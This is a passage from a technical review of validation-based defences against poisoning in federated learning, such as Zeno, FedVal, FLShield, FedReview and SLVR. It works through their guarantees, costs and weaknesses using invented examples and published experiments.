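Xie and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the convergence rate does not depend on noise in the validation loss, and that in theory one example per round would be enough. This cannot be right in general, because their proof averages over all the validation samples the server might have drawn, as if the server would accept the same updates for each. But the server chooses updates by their scores on the sample it drew, so it accepts an update that is harmful overall whenever that update happens to score well enough on that sample.

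Here is an invented case that the theorem's assumptions allow. There is one honest client and one malicious one, and the server keeps the better-scoring update. The honest update lowers the loss by 0.01 on every example. The malicious one lowers it by 0.02 on 60% of examples and raises it by 0.20 on the other 40%, so on average it raises the loss by 0.068. (The size penalty is small enough to ignore.)

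| Validation examples per round | Rounds in which the malicious update wins | Average change in true loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.037 |
| 4 | 13% | about 0 |
| 100 | almost none | −0.010 |

Training makes the model worse with one example per round, and makes no net progress with four because the rare bad rounds cancel the gains from the others. Drawing the examples after clients submit their updates stops an attacker from fitting an update to the sample, but a small sample can still favour a bad update by luck, so the server also needs enough examples.

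### The experiments

Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which either 8 or 12 were faulty. Each client computed its gradient on 100 images, and the server scored the updates on four images. In one set of runs, the faulty clients trained on flipped labels. In the other, they all sent the same reversed gradient.

The results are training curves averaged over ten runs, with no table of accuracies. With no faults and b = 4, Zeno learned as fast as the plain mean. With 8 clients flipping labels, it did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than Krum, the median or the mean. With 12 clients sending reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule under which training did not diverge, though it learned more slowly than without faults.

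The tests with 8 faulty clients are not very informative, because even the plain mean, which has no defence, did well against 8 reversed gradients. The faulty updates were no larger than the honest ones, so they cancelled 8 of the 12 honest updates. The remaining four still moved the model in the right direction, at about a fifth of the usual speed. With 12 faulty clients, the faulty updates outnumber the honest ones and the average points toward higher loss.

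The tests with 12 malicious clients fairly demonstrate that Zeno can survive a malicious majority, but the faults were crude. A reversed gradient raises the loss on almost any example, so four examples are plenty to expose it. Xie and colleagues also found that one example per round was enough in a test with 8 clients flipping labels. Neither fault was designed to evade Zeno's score. An adaptive attacker would look for harmful updates that score just well enough to be accepted.

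The server's four examples also came from the same distribution as the clients' data, and drawing four new ones each round requires a much larger pool. In one experiment the clients held different data from one another, but the server still had access to the entire dataset. Xie and colleagues had volunteer computing in mind, where a coordinator owns all the data and hands out portions of it. In federated learning the server usually has no such access. *Bant* (2025) notes that Zeno needs a representative sample of every device's data when clients differ, and Chen and colleagues add that a sample resembling the clients' private data may raise privacy concerns.

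The theorem guarantees little when clients have different data. In that case, its error floor includes the term 4bG/m. The same assumptions already limit the squared length of the true gradient to at most G, so the bound adds no information once b reaches a quarter of the clients.

### What the scoring costs

With 20 clients, Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, for a total of 20 × 19/2 = 190 comparisons. Zeno evaluates 21 models (the current one and one for each update) on four examples each, for a total of 84 evaluations. Xie and colleagues count a comparison and an evaluation as the same amount of computation, using the approximation that the time to run a network on one example is proportional to its number of parameters. By that count, Zeno needs less computation than Krum and about four times as much as the median.

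Zeno's advantage over Krum depends on the tiny validation sample. With ten examples per round, Zeno would need 210 evaluations. The approximation also understates Zeno's computation, because a convolutional network applies each parameter at many places in an image. Still, the server does less work than a single client, which computes a gradient on 100 images.

### Zeno++: scoring without a ranking

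In asynchronous training the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so it has no others to rank it against. Xie and colleagues adapted their method to this case in Zeno++, which replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold. The server computes its own gradient v on validation examples, rescales each incoming update u to the same length as v, and accepts it if

γ⟨v, u⟩ − ρ‖u‖² ≥ −γε

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and ε is a small allowance. For short steps γ⟨v, u⟩ approximates the drop in loss, so this is nearly Zeno's score, but the server does not have to run the model again for every update. It recomputes v only now and then.

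Because the two vectors have equal length, the test is really about the angle θ between them. With the settings in the experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002, ε = 0.1), an update passes if

cos θ ≥ 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖²

When v is long, an update passes only if it lies within about 90 degrees of the server's own gradient. When ‖v‖² is below about 0.1, even an exactly reversed update passes, although the rescaling then makes it short.

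Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients and set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for validation. The malicious clients sent reversed gradients at ten times the normal size. With 8 of the 10 clients malicious, training with Zeno++ slowed but still made reasonable progress, while training without a defence failed. Kardam, an earlier defence for asynchronous training, also failed and rejected nearly 99% of honest updates.

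Zeno++ had a false positive rate of about 50%, which is high for a server with only two honest clients. A likely reason is that a gradient computed on 128 images is mostly noise, and in a space with so many dimensions a noisy vector is almost perpendicular to v, so which side of the threshold it falls on is a matter of chance. The honest updates that passed were still useful, since the model did much worse when the server ignored the clients and trained only on its 2,500 images.

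### Splitting clients into two groups by loss

A more recent method avoids both b and a fixed threshold. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, let the losses themselves determine how many uploads the server keeps. Clients train for several steps, as in ordinary federated learning, and upload whole models. The server then:

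1. measures the loss of each uploaded model on its trusted dataset
2. places two cluster centres, one at the lowest loss and one at the highest
3. assigns every upload to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups settle (the standard 2-means algorithm)
4. averages the models in the low-loss group to make the new global model.

Sorting models by loss gives the same order as sorting them by how much they reduce the current model's loss, so this is Zeno's ranking without the size penalty. The cut-off is new and falls wherever there is a wide gap between the losses.

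But the algorithm always makes a cut, so it discards the uploads with higher losses even if all the clients are honest. A single extreme loss can also put the cut in the wrong place. Suppose five honest uploads have losses near 1, four malicious ones have losses of 1.6, and a tenth, from a client whose training failed, has a loss of 50. The algorithm then puts only the tenth upload in the high-loss group, and the server averages the four malicious uploads with the honest ones.

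**The guarantee.** Kritharakis and colleagues claim bounded error so long as the server and at least one client are honest. They leave out the full proof but give its main step, for a server that keeps only the single best upload. The loss of that upload on the trusted data is no higher than the average over the honest uploads. If the trusted loss never differs from the true loss by more than δ, then

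true loss of the new model ≤ average true loss of the honest uploads + 2δ

This argument avoids the gap in Zeno's proof because δ bounds the error for every possible model, including whichever one the server picks. The size of the trusted dataset also matters, since δ shrinks as the dataset grows. But the step above does not cover the actual algorithm, which averages a whole group of models. The paper states that the method needs no prior knowledge of the number of attackers, but in a companion paper, described below, some of the same researchers write that the theoretical guarantee requires a known lower bound on the number of honest clients.

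**The tests.** Ten clients, five of them malicious, trained image classifiers for 50 rounds, and the attacks began in round 15. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates or added random noise. These are the average accuracies of the global model after the attack began, in percent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: clustering | CIFAR-10: MultiKrum | CIFAR-10: median | MNIST: clustering | MNIST: MultiKrum | MNIST: median |
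|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Flipped labels | 64.9 | 65.1 | 33.2 | 98.4 | 49.8 | 41.3 |
| Reversed updates | 65.5 | 65.5 | 2.3 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 10.0 |
| Noise | 64.9 | 65.4 | 14.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 12.6 |

Clustering barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Under attack, it lost about two points on CIFAR-10, a small drop given that the system had lost half its training data. The median's accuracy collapsed, as expected when half the clients are malicious. MultiKrum did as well as clustering in most of the tests, but it was given the true number of attackers. Clustering was clearly better only against flipped labels on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, where it reached 88.7% and MultiKrum 43.1%.

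These tests were easy in several respects. Every client had a random share of the same data, and the attackers acted independently and did not adapt to the defence. The server's trusted images came from the official test set, and for CIFAR-10 it had about 5,000 of them, as many as each client had. Kritharakis and colleagues did not check how well the server would have done by training on those images alone, a comparison that was included in the Zeno++ experiments.

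*FedGreed*, the companion paper by Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), replaces the clusters with a greedy rule. The server starts with the lowest-loss upload, averages in the next best, and continues until adding another would raise the loss on its trusted data. Because the server tests the merged model at each step, it would detect when two good uploads make a bad average, the problem Zeno's penalty addressed.

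FedGreed performed well against a large malicious majority when client data were only mildly uneven. With 8 of 10 clients flipping labels on CIFAR-10, it reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 6.3% for MultiKrum. It did badly when the data were very uneven and the attackers added noise. With 3 of 10 clients adding noise on Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy fell to 19.4%, compared with 79.8% for MultiKrum. According to the paper, honest clients with such skewed data reduce the server's loss so little that a malicious upload can score about as well, and the server may then select it.

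### When a poisoned client lowers its own accuracy

All these methods rely on malicious uploads scoring worse than honest ones. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that detects attacks on computer networks and measured how this difference grows with the amount of poison. Three clients each trained a random forest of 100 decision trees that vote on whether traffic is benign or hostile. The data came from CICIDS2017, a standard set of labelled network traffic, and each client had a different mix of attack types. One client reversed the labels on a share of its training examples.

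| Labels reversed | Poisoned client's accuracy | Global model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The global model barely changed because the server pooled all 300 trees and let them vote instead of averaging parameters, so the 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could compare the clients' accuracies on a shared test set, which would expose the poisoned client once it had reversed 40% of its labels. They did not build such a detector. At 20%, the drop is only 0.14 percentage points, and the three clients already differed by 0.07 points on their own test sets when all were honest.

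The figure for 60% is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the attack. With only two classes, reversing a random 60% of the labels is the same as reversing a random 40% and then swapping the class names. A client that is right 97.65% of the time in the first case should therefore be right only about 2% of the time in the second. Either the attack did not work as described or one of the numbers is wrong.

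The study consists of a single simulation with only two honest clients, so it cannot show how much honest clients' accuracies normally vary. A server needs to know this to set a threshold and estimate the false positive rate. The setting also makes poisoning unusually easy to detect, because each client builds its forest from scratch on its own labels. In ordinary federated learning, a client starts every round from the global model and changes it only a little, so a poisoned upload may still be nearly as accurate as the model it started from.

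## Honest clients with unusual data: FedVal

An honest client whose data are rare or one-sided can also upload a model that is much less accurate than the global model it started from. Such uploads are the main source of false positives in performance checks.

### A client with two classes out of ten

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten clients train an image classifier with ten classes. Nine of them have pictures of classes 1 to 8 only. The tenth, a specialist, has pictures of classes 9 and 10 only. A network tends to forget classes that it no longer sees in training, so the specialist's upload does badly on the other eight. The server tests each upload on a balanced validation set, with 100 images per class:

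| Upload | Accuracy, classes 1–8 | Accuracy, classes 9–10 | Overall accuracy | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary client | 80% | 0% | 64% | 1.33 |
| Specialist | 5% | 90% | 22% | 3.71 |

(The losses assume that the ordinary clients give the right class a probability of 0.6 on classes 1 to 8, that the specialist gives it 0.9 on classes 9 and 10, and that all of them give it 0.01 elsewhere.)

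With a threshold of 10 points, the server rejects the specialist every round. The global model then never learns classes 9 and 10, so it cannot score above 80% on a balanced test. A threshold above 42 points would admit the specialist, but also any attacker who destroys less than two thirds of the accuracy.

Ranking by loss is no better. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has learned nothing, but its loss of 2.30 would rank it above the honest specialist.

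Rules that compare uploads only with one another also struggle with such data. *ProDiGy* (2025) compared several such rules with its own on non-IID CIFAR-10, with 3 of 10 clients malicious. In the worst case, the other rules' accuracy was often no better than random guessing, about 10%.

### How FedVal scores an upload

Valadi and colleagues designed FedVal to keep clients like the specialist while excluding attackers. (An unrelated fairness method in *Towards Multi-Objective Statistically Fair Federated Learning* (2022) has the same name.) The server holds a small labelled validation set, balanced across the classes. It measures each upload's loss on every class separately and on the whole set, and gives client d the score

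S_d = Σ_k s₁ · [C + B_k · (L̄_k − L_k,d) / MAD_k] + s_avg · [C + (L̄ − L_d) / MAD]

Here L_k,d is the client's loss on class k, and L̄_k is the average of that loss over the clients in the round. MAD_k is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the clients' losses from L̄_k. The paper's formula for MAD_k mixes up clients and validation examples, but this reading fits the paper's explanation. The last term does the same for the overall loss. The experiments use s₁ = 3, s_avg = 5 and C = 3.

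The constant C gives an average client a positive score. The multiplier B_k increases the importance of classes on which the clients do badly:

B_k = max(1, (L̄_k / L̄)^s₂)

The server then averages the updates, weighting each by its score and counting negative scores as zero. It can therefore reject an upload completely, but it does not have to reject a fixed number of them.

The server adjusts the exponent s₂ during training, starting from 3. In each round, it builds five candidate global models, one with the current s₂ and four with s₂ raised or lowered by 0.5 or 5. It keeps the candidate with the lowest validation loss and starts the next round with that candidate's s₂.

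In the ten-class example, the specialist is five deviations worse than average on eight classes and five better on two. If B_k were 1 for every class, its score would be −10 and its update would count for nothing, so scoring each class separately is not enough to save it. But the average loss on classes 9 and 10 is about 2.65 times the overall average, and this makes B_k large for those two classes:

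| s₂ | Specialist's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 3.5 | 83% |
| 8 | 100% |

These are the five candidates in the first round. The specialist's weight is very sensitive to s₂, and too much weight would make the global model forget the other eight classes. The server uses the validation loss to choose a good compromise.

### Tests under attack

Valadi and colleagues used three datasets. The CIFAR-10 tests used the 40-client set-up mentioned earlier. FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters, had 3,597 clients, one per writer, with 30 picked in each of 200 rounds. ACSIncome, a set of census data on income, had 40 clients, with 15 picked in each of 30 rounds. They split CIFAR-10 using a Dirichlet distribution, which divides up the classes at random and makes clients more different when its parameter α is smaller. They used α = 0.4 for non-IID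 data and α = 1000 for nearly identical clients.

The main baselines were the plain mean, MultiKrum (which discarded half the uploads) and LFR (which discarded 40%). Most results are training curves with no printed accuracies, and they usually show each method's worst run.

In the untargeted attacks, 10% of clients sent updates designed to raise the loss. FedVal had the highest accuracy on FEMNIST and was slightly ahead of LFR on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.4.

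Valadi and colleagues repeated both tests with norm clipping, which shortens any update above a length limit (here about the median length), and with random noise added to the updates. Both techniques come from differential privacy, which limits what an update can reveal about a client's data, though they did not measure how much privacy their version gave. FedVal was still the best on FEMNIST and did about as well as LFR on CIFAR-10, while MultiKrum did worse than the plain mean on FEMNIST. According to the paper, this was probably because the malicious updates did not look like outliers, so MultiKrum discarded honest ones instead.

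The FEMNIST comparison favoured FedVal over LFR in two ways. About 3 of the 30 clients in each round were malicious, but LFR discarded 12 uploads, so about nine of those were honest. LFR's validation set also had the same uneven mix of digits and letters as the training data, while FedVal's validation set and the final test set were both balanced.

In the targeted attacks, 10% or 20% of clients were malicious and labelled their horses as deer. FedVal and LFR both kept the error close to its level without an attack. This attack affects a whole class, and FedVal scores each class directly. A backdoor that affected only a few unusual horses would barely change the loss for that class.

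FedVal still converged when 80% of clients were malicious, while LFR and MultiKrum failed at 40%. LFR's failure was to be expected because it discards only four uploads per round. If 16 of 40 clients are malicious and the server picks 10, it gets five or more malicious ones in about 35% of rounds.

FedVal's success at 80% is more surprising, because its scores are relative to the average client. Suppose that all malicious uploads have the same high loss on every class and all honest ones the same low loss. If a fraction p are malicious, the malicious ones are 1/(2p) deviations worse than average. With B_k = 1, that gives:

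| Malicious share of clients | Deviations worse than average | Share of the total weight they keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 23% |
| 80% | 0.625 | 63% |

So the baseline C, which protects unusual honest clients, also protects attackers once they make up more than a sixth of the round. To exclude attackers when they make up 80% of the round, the server needs large multipliers, which it can reach quickly if some classes are harder than others. For example, if one class has an average loss 1.5 times the overall average and the other nine have B_k = 1, raising s₂ from 3 to 13 takes two rounds and pushes the malicious scores below zero. In this simplified case, the adaptive exponent is essential for robustness as well as fairness.

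Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that colluding clients could manipulate the average, but argue that this is mostly irrelevant for classification because the loss is inherently limited. This is doubtful because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit in theory. One extreme upload among ten would make the other nine look almost equally good, including any that did moderate damage.

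### Tests of fairness

In another CIFAR-10 test, 70% of the clients had no examples of two of the ten classes. With most methods, the global model's accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero. With FedVal, the global model learned them, and with LFR it partly learned them. FedProx is a common method for non-IID data that penalizes clients for moving far from the global model. It did not help, and seemed to make the task harder when combined with FedVal.

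This was an easier problem than the specialist example above. The other 30% of clients had all ten classes, so they would tend to score well overall, and even a simple ranking by loss would place them high. This is probably why LFR partly succeeded.

Lower-case letters are the rarest group in FEMNIST. FedVal raised accuracy on them from 32% under the plain mean to 53%, and accuracy on the more common characters stayed similar. On ACSIncome, Valadi and colleagues also scored uploads on recall for different demographic groups, with s₂ fixed at 30 for this part of the score. Recall is the share of actual positives that the model finds. It rose from 19% to 50% for underrepresented groups.

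Valadi and colleagues describe no attackers in these fairness tests. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that methods for non-IID data should also be tested under poisoning when security matters. This seems particularly important for FedVal, because it gives a large weight to any upload that does well on a neglected class, whether or not the client is honest. Choosing s₂ by validation loss limits only the damage that shows up on the validation set.

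### What the validation set must contain

The server can run FedVal without knowing how many clients are malicious, but it needs labelled examples of every class. If the server in the ten-class example had labelled data for only classes 1 to 8, the specialist would score −58 and get no weight at any value of s₂. To protect a group within a class, or a demographic group, the server also needs to know which examples belong to that group.

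The set can be small. On CIFAR-10, one example per class was enough to stop the untargeted attack, and 75 examples in total were enough for the targeted one. Valadi and colleagues recommend ten per class. *FedLBW* (2026), which also weights clients by their loss on a small balanced set, cites an earlier finding that ten per class are enough to judge the importance of each client's contribution.

However, Valadi and colleagues tested only small validation sets, not ones that differ from the clients' data. A hospital's server might have scans from only one type of machine, and would then give less weight to clients with other machines. FedVal would not correct this, because it chooses s₂ using the same examples. Labelling errors also matter more in a small set. If one of ten examples in a class has the wrong label, and a good model gives that label a probability of 0.01, the mistake adds 0.46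 to the model's loss on the class, which is more than it would add for a less confident model.

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) objects to server-held validation data altogether, as a strong assumption that may also conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. (Some systems, such as SLVR, use the clients' own data to fill the gaps.)

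### Is accuracy the right thing to measure?

In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether a client trained on clean data. An honest client may have low accuracy because it has few examples, trained too briefly or used poor settings. A malicious client may have high accuracy because it trained on the test examples.

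In FedVal, a client with very few pictures may be below average on every class, so no multiplier can make up for its low accuracy. But if its update adds little, the server doesn't lose much by giving it less weight. Rejecting the specialist is more serious, because the global model loses two classes.

An attacker has to know the test examples to train on them, and Zeno prevents this by drawing fresh ones. A harmful update may look useful even without that knowledge. *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (2025) proposes comparing each update with the gradient on a validation set, but reports that this can fail when updates trained on adversarial examples point in a similar direction to that gradient.

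Raza and colleagues instead examine how a model processes its inputs. The server trains a reference model on public data and records the activity in its last hidden layer. It then trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise normal activity. To test an upload, the server runs it on held-out public data and rejects it if the auditor classifies too many of its responses as abnormal.

This method avoids judging clients by accuracy, but Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the public data must still cover every class. The method also may not accept the specialist, whose network might respond abnormally to the eight classes it has forgotten. They tested it on heart recordings and human activity recognition, and report better detection than earlier methods.

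### A later comparison

*Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses FedVal as a baseline for FAVD, a method in which clients screen their own data for anomalies before training. The comparison used CIFAR-10 split among 100 clients, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.1 (very uneven) to 10. Either 1 or 50 of the clients were malicious, and these altered half of their training images so that the model would misclassify them.

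The results for FedVal appear only in graphs. With 50 malicious clients, accuracy fell by between about 4 and 14 points under the six defences compared. At a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and without a defence, it fell by 61 points when the attackers altered 30% of their images and by 71 when they altered all of them. FedVal therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage, though FAVD did better with both 1 and 50 malicious clients.

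The comparison favoured FAVD because its screening looks for altered images, which is how these attackers poisoned their data. Kumar and colleagues leave flipped labels to future work and assume that malicious clients cannot interfere with the screening on their own machines. FedVal does not need that assumption, but it was slower. A run took about 670 seconds, compared with 530 for FAVD, 500 for Krum and 485 with no defence.

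## Validation on clients' private data: SLVR

FedVal needs only a few labelled examples per class, but those examples must resemble the clients' data, and the server must be able to test each upload separately. Many deployments meet neither condition. A group of hospitals may have no shared set of scans, which is often why they chose federated learning. Even a set assembled at the start becomes outdated as patients and machines change. Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the updates, so it cannot test them individually.

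### Secure aggregation and computing on secrets

Servers use secure aggregation because an update can reveal the client's training data. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker searches for images that would produce the update it has seen. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 in *FLShield* and measured how far the reconstructions were from the real images, on a perceptual scale where 0 means identical. The best reconstruction from a single client's update scored 0.09.

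Secret sharing is one way to hide the updates. In the invented example below, each of three clients has a one-number update, and three computing parties do the addition. All sums keep only their last two digits, so 96 stands for −4.

| | Update | Share for party 1 | Share for party 2 | Share for party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 12 | 58 | 31 | 23 |
| Client B | 7 | 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Client C | −4 | 14 | 66 | 16 |
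| Total | 15 | 62 | 42 | 11 |

Client A picks its first two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to 12 modulo 100. Party 1 sees only 58, which could come from any update. Each party adds up its own column, and the three totals come to 115, which is 15 modulo 100, the correct sum. A real update has thousands or millions of numbers, and the client splits each one the same way.

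If client B's 7 was poisoned, the server cannot tell from the total of 15. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Shielding Collaborative Learning* that a server using secure aggregation cannot look for anomalous updates by any method. Even if the global model were found to be poisoned, the server could not tell which client had poisoned it.

*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attempts to check hidden updates with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that its update obeys a rule without revealing the update. These proofs work for simple rules, such as a limit on the update's length, but a short update can still make the model worse.

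Secure multi-party computation is more flexible, because the parties can calculate almost anything from the shares and reveal only the final answer. Multiplication is harder than addition. In the scheme that SLVR uses, each of three parties holds two of the three shares of every secret. To multiply A's 12 by B's 7, the parties expand (58 + 31 + 23) × (90 + 45 + 72) into nine products. For each product, at least one party holds both shares. Each party calculates three products, and their subtotals of 20, 62 and 2 add up to 84. They must then exchange messages so that each again holds two shares of the result. The parties can therefore test a hidden model on hidden data, but slowly, because a neural network's prediction takes a great many multiplications.

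### Voting on averaged models

Letting clients see and test each other's models takes fewer resources. In Zhao and colleagues' main set-up, the server picks 50 of 100 clients per round, shuffles their updates and averages them in groups of five. It sends each of the ten resulting sub-models to three clients who did not contribute to it. These clients run the sub-model on their own data and report, for each class, only whether it classifies that class correctly. A count of correct answers would contain more information, but a malicious tester could report an extremely high count for a poisoned sub-model.

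If r of the e testers complain, the server gives the sub-model the weight

v · [1 − 4(r − 1)²/(e − 2)²]

or zero if this is negative. (The formula makes sense only from one complaint upwards; without complaints the sub-model presumably keeps its full weight.) With v = 0.5 and three testers, one complaint halves the weight and two complaints remove the sub-model. Halving the weight of a poisoned sub-model cut the attack's success rate to about 15%, so a single honest tester does most of the work.

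The attack therefore gets through at full strength only if all three testers are malicious. Zhao and colleagues put the probability of this at 0.0003 per sub-model when 10 of 100 participating clients are malicious, and call it negligible. With ten sub-models per round, it would happen about once in 300 rounds. An attack that needs many rounds would fail at that rate, but they also point out that a backdoor attack can succeed in a single round.

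Malicious testers could also lie by complaining about every sub-model made up only of honest updates. The server would then halve the weight of about 27% of these sub-models and discard another 3%. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

For non-IID data, each client first tells the server which classes it has plenty of, and the server asks it to test only those. The server has to trust these reports, so an attacker who claims to have examples of a rare class would get to test models on that class more often.

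### Scoring blends class by class: FLShield

Random groups mix honest and malicious updates. FLShield instead tests blends of similar updates. In one version, each blend is 25% one client's update and 75% a weighted average of the others. The updates most similar to that client's get the most weight, and updates that point the opposite way get none. In the other version, the server sorts the updates into clusters and averages each cluster.

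Blending protects privacy. The best reconstruction from a clustered blend scored 0.48 on the perceptual scale, compared with 0.09 from a single update. Blending also makes the test more reliable. When Kabir and colleagues had clients test single updates instead, the defence failed. They attribute the failure to models trained on one client's data generalising less well.

The testers are randomly chosen clients. For each class, they report how much a blend lowers the loss compared with the previous global model. The server then:

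1. removes testers whose reports are outliers
2. averages the remaining reports for each blend
3. scores each blend by its worst class, since a targeted attack may harm only one
4. keeps the better half of the blends, and averages the original updates behind them after shortening any that are too long.

False reports stand out because honest testers' reports largely agree. In one test where half of each client's data came from a single class, the average distance between reports was 0.0128 for clients with different main classes and 0.0126 for clients with the same one. Scoring each class separately makes this possible because it keeps a tester's main class from dominating its report.

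Kabir and colleagues also tested FLShield against colluding testers who knew the defence and designed their reports to pass the outlier filter while favouring poisoned blends. With 40% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, FLShield still rejected at least 90% of the poisoned updates. Without the filter, it rejected only 10% in one such test. When testers reported accuracy instead of loss, 26% of the poisoned blends got through, but none did when they reported loss. Loss also did better than error rate in Fang and colleagues' best result.

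FLShield discards half of the blends even when nobody attacks. It also requires an honest server, which sees every update. Kabir and colleagues outline a variant in which two servers hold shares of the updates and build the blends together, but they report no measurements of it.

### Ranking single updates: FedReview

Most of the earlier checks had to assume how many clients were malicious. In *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the clients estimate this number. In a typical round, 10 of 100 clients train and another 10 review the results. Each reviewer uses its own training data to measure the loss of every updated model. It then ranks the models and counts those whose loss exceeds the median by more than the median deviation.

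The server takes the median of these counts, n, as the number of poisoned updates. Each update gets one vote from every reviewer that ranks it among the n worst, and the server removes the n updates with the most votes.

This cut-off is strict. By definition, about half of the losses are further from the median than the median deviation. If the losses are spread evenly on both sides, a quarter exceed the cut-off even when every client is honest, so the server would typically drop two or three honest updates out of ten. This did not reduce accuracy on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records that Zheng and colleagues had divided randomly among the clients. Without an attack, accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 85.5% for the plain mean.

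In the next test, 20% of clients sent the average update multiplied by −5, and malicious reviewers ranked poisoned updates above honest ones. FedReview reached 83.0% accuracy on Purchase-100, compared with 52.1% for the trimmed mean and 0.4% with no defence.

The vote works as long as fewer than half of the reviewers are malicious. Zheng and colleagues calculate that honest reviewers will equal or outnumber malicious ones in over 99% of rounds, but this includes ties. Honest reviewers have a majority in about 97.5% of rounds, so a run of 100 rounds will probably have two or three in which the vote could fail.

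FedReview is the least private of the three systems. It sends every client's update to ten other clients, any of whom could try to reconstruct that client's training data from it.

### How SLVR tests an upload

SLVR also validates models on the clients' data, but keeps both the models and the data private. Its computing parties can be servers run by different organisations, or selected clients. The privacy guarantee requires that fewer than half of these parties are dishonest, so if there are three, at most one can be. Malicious clients can send anything and collude with a dishonest computing party.

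One version of SLVR assumes that a dishonest computing party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. The stronger version also allows for a party that breaks the protocol. Such a party can stop the computation but cannot make the others accept a wrong result.

A round with m clients works as follows, where c is the assumed number of malicious ones:

1. Each client splits its update and a random sample of its training examples into shares, and sends these to the computing parties.
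2. For each client, the parties randomly draw a committee of 2c + 1 clients. The committee members do no testing themselves; they only supply the examples.
3. For each member's examples, the parties calculate the accuracy of the client's model minus the accuracy of the previous global model.
4. They sort these 2c + 1 differences, drop the c/2 highest and the c/2 lowest, and average the rest to get the client's score.
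5. They rank the clients by score and give a weight of 1 to the best m − c and 0 to the others. An update also gets 0 if its length exceeds a set multiple of the median length.
6. They multiply each update by its weight, add up the results, and reveal only the total.

All intermediate values, including the scores and weights, stay secret-shared. The parties can remove an update from the sum by multiplying it by a hidden zero, without learning whose update it is. However, this also means the server cannot ban a client that fails the test every round.

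Choi and colleagues include the length limit because the accuracy test is less dependable early in training. They also tested a variant that replaces accuracy with the model's average confidence in its own top answer. This variant needs no labels and takes about half as long, because it does not evaluate the previous global model. However, a model that is confidently wrong would score well.

The trimming in step 4 is meant to limit the effect of lying clients, who can supply examples with false labels. Suppose that c = 2, so each committee has five members, and that a liar gives an honest client the worst possible score (−1) and a malicious client the best (+1).

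| Client tested | Liars on the committee | The five differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | −1.0, 0, +0.1, +0.1, +0.2 | +0.07 |
| Malicious | 1 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, +1.0 | −0.17 |
| Malicious | 2 | −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, +1.0, +1.0 | +0.23 |

In the last row the malicious client beats the honest one, although three of the five committee members are honest. A committee of 2c + 1 always has an honest majority, but it may contain c liars, and trimming removes only c/2 values from each end. This matters less in a larger system. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, a committee has 21 members and trimming can handle five liars. A random committee contains more than five liars only about 0.5% of the time.

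Trimming also disadvantages an honest client with rare data. If its model helps only a few committee members, the parties drop those members' high scores.

### When the clients' data change

Clients share new validation examples every round, so the validation set changes along with their data. Choi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients that started with MNIST digits. Every 100 or 250 rounds, 20 of them switched to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In another version, 20 new clients with SVHN data joined.

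The rival methods checked each update's length or its distance from a reference update. Training on the house numbers in SVHN produced much longer updates than training on MNIST, so the methods with limits based on a fixed MNIST set rejected every update from the SVHN clients. A limit based on the median length had the same problem. SLVR accepted enough of these updates for the global model to learn both kinds of digit.

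For these tests, however, Choi and colleagues turned off SLVR's own length limit, which is also based on the median. With the limit on, SLVR might well have rejected the same clients. Choi and colleagues also describe no attackers in these tests, so the tests do not show that one configuration of SLVR can both resist attacks and adapt to new data.

### Accuracy under attack

In the attack tests, 100 clients trained on moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), and 10 of them were malicious. The four rivals were:

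- a limit on the length of an update, based on the previous round's median
- a limit on length, based on public data
- a limit on the distance from a reference update trained on public data
- a test of the angle between an update and the previous change to the global model, with a threshold from public data.

Choi and colleagues set aside 10,000 training images as the public data. Most methods scored within a few points of each other against added noise, flipped labels and reversed updates. SLVR was sometimes slightly worse. Under added noise on SVHN, it reached 86.8%, compared with 92.1% for the best rival.

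The adaptive attacks separated them. These are the test accuracies of the global model after 500 rounds, in percent:

| Dataset | Length (median) | Length (public data) | Distance | Angle | SLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.3 | 45.4 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 97.4 |
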